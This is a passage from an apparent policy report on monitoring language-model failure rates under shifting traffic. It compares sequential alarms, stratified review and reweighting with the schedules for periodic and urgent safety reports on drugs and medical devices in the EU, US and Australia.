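The faster reviewers work, the fewer additional failures users encounter before an alarm detects a rise in the failure rate. Suppose a service has a million conversations a day and its failure rate jumps from 0.1% to 0.5%, which adds 4,000 failures a day. If the alarm needs 3,000 reviewed conversations and reviewers read 2,000 every four weeks, detection will take six weeks, and users will encounter about 168,000 additional failures in that time. If reviewers read 1,000 a day, detection will take three days, and users will encounter about 12,000.

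Smaller increases in risk take longer to detect. For a related sequential method, *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) found that the expected delay depends inversely on the size of the increase. A backlog of unread conversations adds to the delay, although Podkopaev and Ramdas's method can handle labels that arrive late and in batches.

### Reviewing more of the riskiest conversations

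Reviewers can detect some rises in the failure rate sooner by reading more conversations from a rare, high-risk category. Suppose the category makes up 1% of traffic, and the model fails in 5% of conversations in that category and 0.05% of all others. The overall failure rate is about 0.1%. If the rate within the category triples to 15%, the overall rate rises to about 0.2%.

In a random sample of 2,000 conversations, only about 20 would come from the category, and the expected number of failures would rise from two to four. If reviewers instead read 1,000 conversations from the category and 1,000 others, the number of failures they found in the category would rise from about 50 to about 150. The developer then weights each group's failure rate by that group's share of current traffic.

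Each failure in the category adds 0.001 percentage points to the estimate, while each failure in the rest adds 0.099. The alarm for the category becomes far more sensitive, but the developer learns less about the rest of traffic. Even if reviewers found no failures in the other 1,000 conversations, the failure rate there could be as high as 0.3%. The developer therefore needs enough ordinary conversations to notice failures outside the category, including failures on dangerous prompts that the classifier missed.

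Reviewers may also want to change what they sample as they go, for example by reading more conversations about medicines after finding two bad answers. That can invalidate an ordinary test. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) notes that e-values, the measure of evidence behind the betting test, control false alarms under any sampling scheme. Reviewers still need to reweight the failures they find this way before making a claim about the overall rate.

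### Which alarm calls for new tests

When an alarm sounds, the developer must decide whether the old test results still apply within each category. Prinster and colleagues make a similar distinction with a hypothetical tool that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening infection. If patients become somewhat younger, reweighting the original data is enough, because it included many young adults. The developer needs new data if patients become much older than any in the original data, or if a new strain makes the infection more severe in children.

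For a language model, the rule could be:

| Alarm | What the developer finds | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Familiar kinds of prompt in new proportions | Reweight the old results |
| Input | Prompts unlike those in the test, including new content within an old category | Run new tests on those prompts |
| Risk | A new task mix, with the same failure rates within categories | Reweight the old results and correct the claim |
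| Risk | A higher failure rate within a category, or no clear cause | Check the grader and the model's settings, then run new tests |

To tell the first two cases apart, the developer can train the old-or-new classifier separately within each large category. If the classifier can distinguish old health questions from new ones, the content of those questions has changed, and the developer should read the ones it most confidently labels as new. Podkopaev and Ramdas point out that the usual statistical guarantees for reweighting become worthless when the old data don't cover the new uses.

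If a valid reweighting leaves the bound too high, the developer doesn't have to repeat the whole test. Suppose the developer ran 2,700 coding prompts and 300 health prompts without a failure, and health has since grown from 10% to 20% of traffic. Reweighting raises the bound from 0.1% to 0.2%. If the developer runs 300 more health prompts and none fails, the bound returns to 0.1%.

If the failure rate has risen above the claimed bound, new tests can show how large the rise is and where it comes from, but they can't make the bound valid again. The developer must fix the model or publish a higher bound. If the failures are dangerous, the developer should also restrict the affected use while the tests run.

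If only a few failures set off a risk alarm, they may be too few to show whether the failure rate has changed within any category. Running new tests is then safer than reweighting the old failure rates, which may no longer hold.

Input alarms can detect large changes in the task mix, which supports the trigger view. But they can miss rare dangerous uses, which favours the monitoring view when reviewers can read enough conversations.

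## Renewal schedules for drugs and medical devices

For decades, drug companies have had to file both scheduled and urgent safety reports. The current US rule on reporting side effects dates from 1985. A company tests a drug in trials before approval, files safety reports at fixed intervals afterwards, and reports within days when a patient has a serious reaction that the drug's label doesn't mention.

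### Why approved drugs need further checks

By the rule of three, a trial in which 3,000 people take a new drug and none has liver failure still allows for a risk of up to 0.1%. If the true risk is one in 10,000, such a trial will probably produce no cases, but about 100 of every million people who take the drug after approval will have liver failure.

Approved drugs also reach people whom trials often exclude, such as pregnant women, people with kidney disease and people who take several other medicines. Doctors may also prescribe a drug for a condition that the regulator never assessed, which is called off-label use. A six-month trial can't show what happens after ten years of treatment, just as a test of opening prompts can't show how a model behaves in its fiftieth reply.

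Failures are harder to recognise in a drug than in a model. A patient who has a heart attack while taking a drug might have had one anyway, so researchers have to compare the number of heart attacks with the number they would expect without the drug. A reviewer can tell that a chatbot failed by reading its instructions for making chlorine gas, without a comparison group.

### How often manufacturers report

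In the EU, drug companies submit periodic safety update reports, which reassess whether a drug's benefits still outweigh its risks. *Directive 2001/83/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001) sets the default schedule. Reports are due at least every six months for the first two years after the drug goes on sale, once a year for the next two years, and every three years after that. Companies must also report every six months between approval and launch.

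This default applies only where regulators haven't chosen another interval. The European Medicines Agency's *Periodic safety update reports (PSURs)* explains that a legally binding list of active substances overrides both the default and any interval in a drug's own authorisation. Regulators first published the list in October 2012. According to the agency's *Introductory cover note to the List of European Union reference dates* (2019), national authorities proposed intervals based on what they knew about each substance's risks. Generic drugs, long-established drugs and traditional herbal medicines are usually exempt, but regulators can ask for a report if they have safety concerns.

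The European Parliament approved new medicines rules on 25 November 2026 (Euronews, *European Parliament approves new EU medicines rules. What happens next?*, 2026), so the default may change.

The federal rule *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences* (eCFR) requires US companies to report more often, every quarter for three years after approval and then once a year. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can extend the quarterly phase, restart it later or set different dates.

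For medical devices, the EU varies the interval by risk instead of by age. The four classes run from class I (low risk) through IIa and IIb to class III (high risk). The intervals below come from the original text of *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017) and the two drug rules.

| Product | Routine safety report | Exceptions and other dates |
|---|---|---|
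| EU drugs | Every 6 months for 2 years, yearly for 2 years, then every 3 years | The binding list overrides this; most generics are exempt |
| US drugs | Quarterly for 3 years, then yearly | The FDA can restart quarterly reports or set other dates |
| EU devices, classes IIb and III | At least yearly | Custom-made devices keep the report in separate documentation |
| EU devices, class IIa | At least every 2 years | Sooner when necessary |
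| EU devices, class I | When necessary | A simpler report with no fixed interval |

A drug that went on sale on the day of its approval would need eight reports in its first ten years under the EU default and 19 under the US rule.

A regulator may receive information months after the company does. A US company has 30 days after the end of a quarter to submit its report, so a side effect that it learns about on the first day of the quarter may reach the FDA four months later. In the yearly phase, the company has 60 days after the anniversary, so the delay can be 14 months.

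The regulator then needs time to assess the report. For a drug sold in several EU countries, one country's experts have 60 days to write an assessment, the company and the other countries have 30 days to comment, and the experts have 15 more days to revise it. A committee votes at its next meeting. If reports are due every six months and each step takes all the time allowed, the committee votes on one report more than halfway to the next.

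The contents of these reports are also relevant to traffic drift. Drug companies must estimate how many people have taken the drug. Makers of devices in class IIa and above must estimate the size and other characteristics of the population using the device and, where practicable, how often people use it. They must restate their conclusions about benefits and risks in the same report. A manufacturer whose device has spread from hospitals to private homes would therefore have to describe the new users, even if the device itself was the same.

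The EU may soon require device reports less often. The European Commission proposed the change in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), as part of a package that it estimates would save more than €3 billion a year. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025), makers of class IIb and III devices would update their reports after the first year and then every two years, or when there is a significant change. Makers of class IIa devices would update theirs only when necessary. The proposal isn't law yet. Parliament's health committee adopted its position on 3 December 2026, according to Calea Europeană's Romanian news report *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*.

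The Commission justifies the package mainly by cost and complexity, and in its evaluation it attributes some of the burden to redundant reporting. Critics of fixed reporting for AI models make the same complaint. The complaint is not evidence that longer intervals are as safe as shorter ones, and the Commission didn't carry out a formal impact assessment.

### Urgent reports and rising failure rates

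US companies must tell the FDA within 15 days about any reaction that is both serious and unexpected, because routine reports would be far too slow if a drug had started to kill people. "Serious" includes death, hospitalisation, lasting disability and birth defects. "Unexpected" means that the drug's current label doesn't list the reaction, or lists only a milder or less specific version. For example, if the label lists only raised liver enzymes and a patient's liver tissue dies, the reaction counts as unexpected.

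The company must report such a case whether or not it believes the drug was responsible. The rule also covers overdoses and abuse, so the company can't leave out a death just because the patient misused the drug. An AI developer that excluded jailbreaks from its incident reports would apply a weaker standard.

Medical device manufacturers in the EU also have 15 days to report most serious incidents. The limit is ten days for a death or an unexpected serious decline in someone's health, and two days for a serious threat to public health. A manufacturer that isn't sure whether an incident qualifies must report it anyway. The Commission has proposed extending the 15-day limit to 30 days for the less severe incidents, while keeping the shorter limits for deaths and public health threats.

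The US 15-day rule does not cover an increase in how often a known side effect occurs. Suppose a drug's label lists severe bleeding, and doctors begin to prescribe the drug to older patients who bleed more easily. Even if bleeding becomes five times as common, every case is still "expected", because the definition of "unexpected" covers greater severity but not greater frequency. The company would include these cases in its next quarterly or yearly report. Similarly, a change in a language model's traffic would often make known kinds of failure more common without producing a new kind.

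EU device rules require a manufacturer to file a trend report for any statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of non-serious incidents or expected side effects that could make the device's risks unacceptable. The manufacturer measures the increase against the foreseeable frequency in its own technical documents. Its surveillance plan must specify the statistical method and the observation period, which makes it harder to look at the data first and then choose a test that is unlikely to flag an increase.

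For example, suppose a manufacturer expects ten minor incidents in a period with 10,000 uses and records 20. Chance alone would produce 20 or more in only about one in 290 such periods, so the increase is statistically significant. A trend report is the closest thing in these rules to an alarm on a failure-rate bound, since both compare current failures with a rate that the company stated beforehand. But the manufacturer decides what rate was foreseeable, and a company that states a high rate will rarely have to report an increase.

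### New uses and planned changes

When a company wants to sell an approved drug for a new disease or a new group of patients, it normally has to apply to the regulator again. If the regulator agrees, the old safety record no longer covers everyone who will take the drug, and several countries can then ask for more frequent reports:

- **United States:** The FDA can restart quarterly reports after it approves a major supplement, meaning a significant change to the original approval. The restart isn't automatic, because the FDA has to notify the company in writing.
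- **European Union:** Regulators can change a substance's interval after a safety concern or when a company extends its product line. A change takes effect six months after publication, although regulators can request an extra report in the meantime.
- **Australia:** The medicines regulator, the TGA, usually requires yearly reports for three years after a drug's registration or after changes to that registration.

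Australia's practice comes closest to restarting the reporting schedule when a drug's approved use expands. If a drug was registered in 2015 and approved for children in 2026, its maker could have to file yearly reports until 2029, as if the drug were new.

These resets depend on an application or on a regulator noticing a problem. If doctors start prescribing a drug off-label and the company never applies for the new use, the schedule stays the same unless a regulator steps in. Users routinely put language models to new uses in the same way, since they don't need approval to start asking a coding assistant about their medication.

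Makers of medical software may want to update it several times a year and can't wait for a full review each time. Congress gave the FDA explicit authority in December 2022 to approve predetermined change control plans, and the FDA finalised its guidance on plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024. In such a plan, a manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes later without a new application.

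Suppose a company sells software that looks for strokes on brain scans. The company's plan allows it to retrain the software every year, provided that the new version finds at least 90% of strokes on 2,000 scans it has never processed. A version that finds 92% can go to hospitals at once, but one that also looks for tumours needs a separate application because the plan doesn't include tumours.

The European Commission's proposal would let device makers agree on similar plans with notified bodies, which certify devices in the EU. It would also abolish the usual five-year limit on certificates and replace recertification with periodic reviews in proportion to the device's risk. The health committee wants to go further and exempt certain updates from a complete new assessment.

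A change control plan covers changes to the software and doesn't by itself require a new test when the patient population changes. In September 2025, the FDA asked the public how companies should measure the performance of AI-enabled devices in everyday use. It noted that performance can change when clinical practice, patient demographics or data inputs change, and asked what should trigger further evaluation. The request imposed no duties. Earlier that year, a draft FDA guidance recommended that manufacturers describe how they would monitor such devices after sale.

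An AI developer could adapt the idea to changes in use by committing to a trigger and a response. For example, if health questions exceeded 20% of traffic, the developer would run 3,000 new health prompts within two weeks and restrict medical advice if the resulting failure-rate bound was above 0.1%.

### What regulators discover after approval

Regulators often find safety problems years after they approve a drug. In a 2017 study in the medical journal JAMA, Downing and colleagues examined 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. They found that 71 of the drugs (32%) later had at least one of three safety actions: a withdrawal for safety reasons, a new boxed warning (the FDA's most prominent kind) or a public safety communication. Among those 71, the median time from approval to the first action was 4.2 years.

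At least half of the first actions therefore came after the three years in which US companies report every quarter. Under the EU default, a drug would already have moved to three-yearly reports by then. This is some evidence that regulators should keep monitoring products that are no longer new, but it doesn't show that they would have found the problems sooner with more frequent reports. The FDA may have spent years collecting cases before it acted, and companies keep sending urgent reports for as long as they sell a drug.

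The study also doesn't measure drift. A harm that affects one patient in 10,000 can be discovered after four years even if the same kinds of people take the drug throughout, because cases take time to accumulate. For a language model, the equivalent would be discovering a rare failure that the original 0.1% bound allowed for. Only three of the actions were withdrawals, and some of the communications concerned risks that doctors could manage, so the 32% isn't the share of drugs that turned out to be too dangerous to sell.

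Most side effects never reach a regulator. In a 2006 review of 37 studies, Hazell and Shakir found that doctors and patients failed to report a median of 94% of them. For specific serious reactions, the median was 85%. If a million people start a drug each year and one in 100,000 has a serious reaction, about ten people a year will have one, and the regulator might hear about one or two of them.

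The reporting rate can also change. If a newspaper article leads doctors to report 30% of serious cases instead of 15%, the number of reports doubles while the risk stays the same. The number of complaints from chatbot users can likewise change without any change in the failure rate.

Companies also miss the deadline for urgent reports. Ma, Marinovic and Karaca-Mandic studied about 1.6 million reports of serious and unexpected reactions that the FDA received between 2004 and 2014. About 10% arrived after the 15-day limit, and reports that involved a death were more likely to be late. The deadline was legally binding, and companies could lose their approval if they failed to report. Companies would probably miss a voluntary deadline for AI incidents at least as often.

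### Weekly checks on a new vaccine

Health agencies can avoid some of this under-reporting by searching medical records themselves. In the United States, the Vaccine Safety Datalink connects the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention with large healthcare organisations that hold records on millions of patients. Its researchers can check every week whether, for example, people who received a new vaccine are having more seizures than expected.

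Weekly checks cause the same false-alarm problem as repeated checks of a model's failure rate, so the researchers use a sequential test called maxSPRT, short for maximised sequential probability ratio test. Kulldorff and colleagues described it in 2011. The betting test for model failures required the developer to choose in advance which higher failure rate to look for. MaxSPRT instead uses whatever higher rate fits the data best so far. If c is the number of cases and μ is the number expected without any added risk, the score is

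score = c × ln(c/μ) − (c − μ), when c is greater than μ

The score is zero when there are no more cases than expected. Suppose researchers expect four seizures by a certain week. The score is 3.2 if they find 10 and 4.1 if they find 11. With a threshold of 3.5, the 11th seizure would set off the alarm.

The researchers don't have to guess the size of the risk beforehand, because they use the rate that best fits the data. To allow for picking that rate after seeing the data, they calculate a threshold that keeps the total chance of a false alarm at 5%, up to a preset limit on the number of expected cases. An AI developer who wanted to monitor a model indefinitely would need a different threshold or a different test.

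The Datalink used this approach for MMRV, which combines the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine with the chickenpox vaccine. The FDA licensed it in September 2005. In February 2008, 29 months later, Klein and colleagues alerted the government's vaccine advisory committee to preliminary evidence that MMRV doubled the risk of fever-related seizures compared with separate injections. The committee withdrew its preference for the combined vaccine that month.

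In the early data, about nine in 10,000 toddlers had such a seizure seven to ten days after the combined vaccine, compared with four in 10,000 after separate injections. In a trial with 3,000 children in each group, the expected numbers of seizures would have been 2.7 and 1.2, too small a difference to distinguish from chance. The researchers needed data on tens of thousands of vaccinated children to find the difference, and they spent most of the 29 months collecting those data and confirming the result.

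The case shows that a sequential test can find a rare harm that trials were too small to detect. It is less informative about drift, because the vaccine went to the children it was meant for. An alarm of this kind also needs investigation, and here the researchers had to check medical records to confirm that the children had had seizures caused by fever.

### How prescriptions differ from prompts

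Prescribing usually changes over years, because doctors have habits, guidelines take time to revise, and patients need a prescription for most new drugs. Chatbot users can try something new as soon as they think of it. Sales outreach at least doubled its share of Claude's API traffic in three months. If that rate had continued, its share would have at least quadrupled in the six months that a change to the EU's list takes to come into force.

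The EU's default intervals would therefore be too long for many models. A category whose share of traffic doubles every six months could grow from 1% to more than 60% in the three years between later reports, although growth would probably slow before then.

Regulators shorten the interval between safety reports when a product spreads unusually fast. During the COVID-19 vaccination campaign, EU regulators asked manufacturers for monthly safety summaries in addition to the reports due every six months. A popular chatbot reaches new users at least as quickly as those vaccines did.

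Chatbot developers can observe much more about how their product is used than drug companies can. A drug company sells pills and learns little about who takes them, while a chatbot developer can often draw a random sample of actual conversations. Suppose a model fails in one conversation in 100,000, and a service has a million conversations a day. Reviewers who read 3,000 random conversations a day would find about 11 failures a year. They could estimate a failure rate from these, which a drug regulator can't do from one or two voluntary reports.

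That advantage is limited because the developer can read bad advice about a drug dose but usually can't find out whether the user followed it, whereas a hospital would record a resulting poisoning.

Two further differences make language model traffic harder to predict than prescribing. People deliberately write new jailbreaks, whereas nobody is trying to make most drugs fail, although bacteria and viruses do evolve resistance to some. Regulators can also recognise a new use of a drug because it isn't on the list of approved uses, but a general-purpose chatbot has no such list.

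The tapering schedule transfers to language models worse than any other part of drug regulation. Regulators can reasonably ask for fewer reports as a drug ages because its chemistry doesn't change and each year of use adds evidence about the same risks. A model's traffic may not settle down. The share of ChatGPT messages about work kept falling long after launch, and DeepSeek's share of Vercel's traffic jumped within a month. A developer has good reason to report often in the first months, when it knows least about its users, but it should report less often only after the task mix has stopped changing. Many companies would replace the model before the EU's phase of three-yearly reports began.

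Urgent reporting also suits severe language model failures. A single conversation in which a model helps somebody build a weapon deserves attention within days, whatever the overall failure rate. But urgent reports aren't enough to renew a bound, because they don't show how many conversations went well. To renew it, the developer would need something like the EU's trend reports, which compare current failures with a stated rate.

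Restarting the renewal schedule when a new use appears suits traffic drift best, provided that the developer changes the trigger. A drug company has to apply for a new use before it can advertise the drug for it. Chatbot users can start a new use without applying to anyone, so the developer would have to monitor the task mix and treat a large enough shift as a new use. Suppose a model has moved from monthly to six-monthly renewals because its traffic was stable. If the share of health questions then doubles, the developer could test the model on them immediately and return to monthly renewals until the share levels off.

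Drug and device rules combine routine reports, urgent reports and resets, which supports using the calendar and trigger views together. The rare harms that surfaced years after approval are a reason to be wary of the per-model view.
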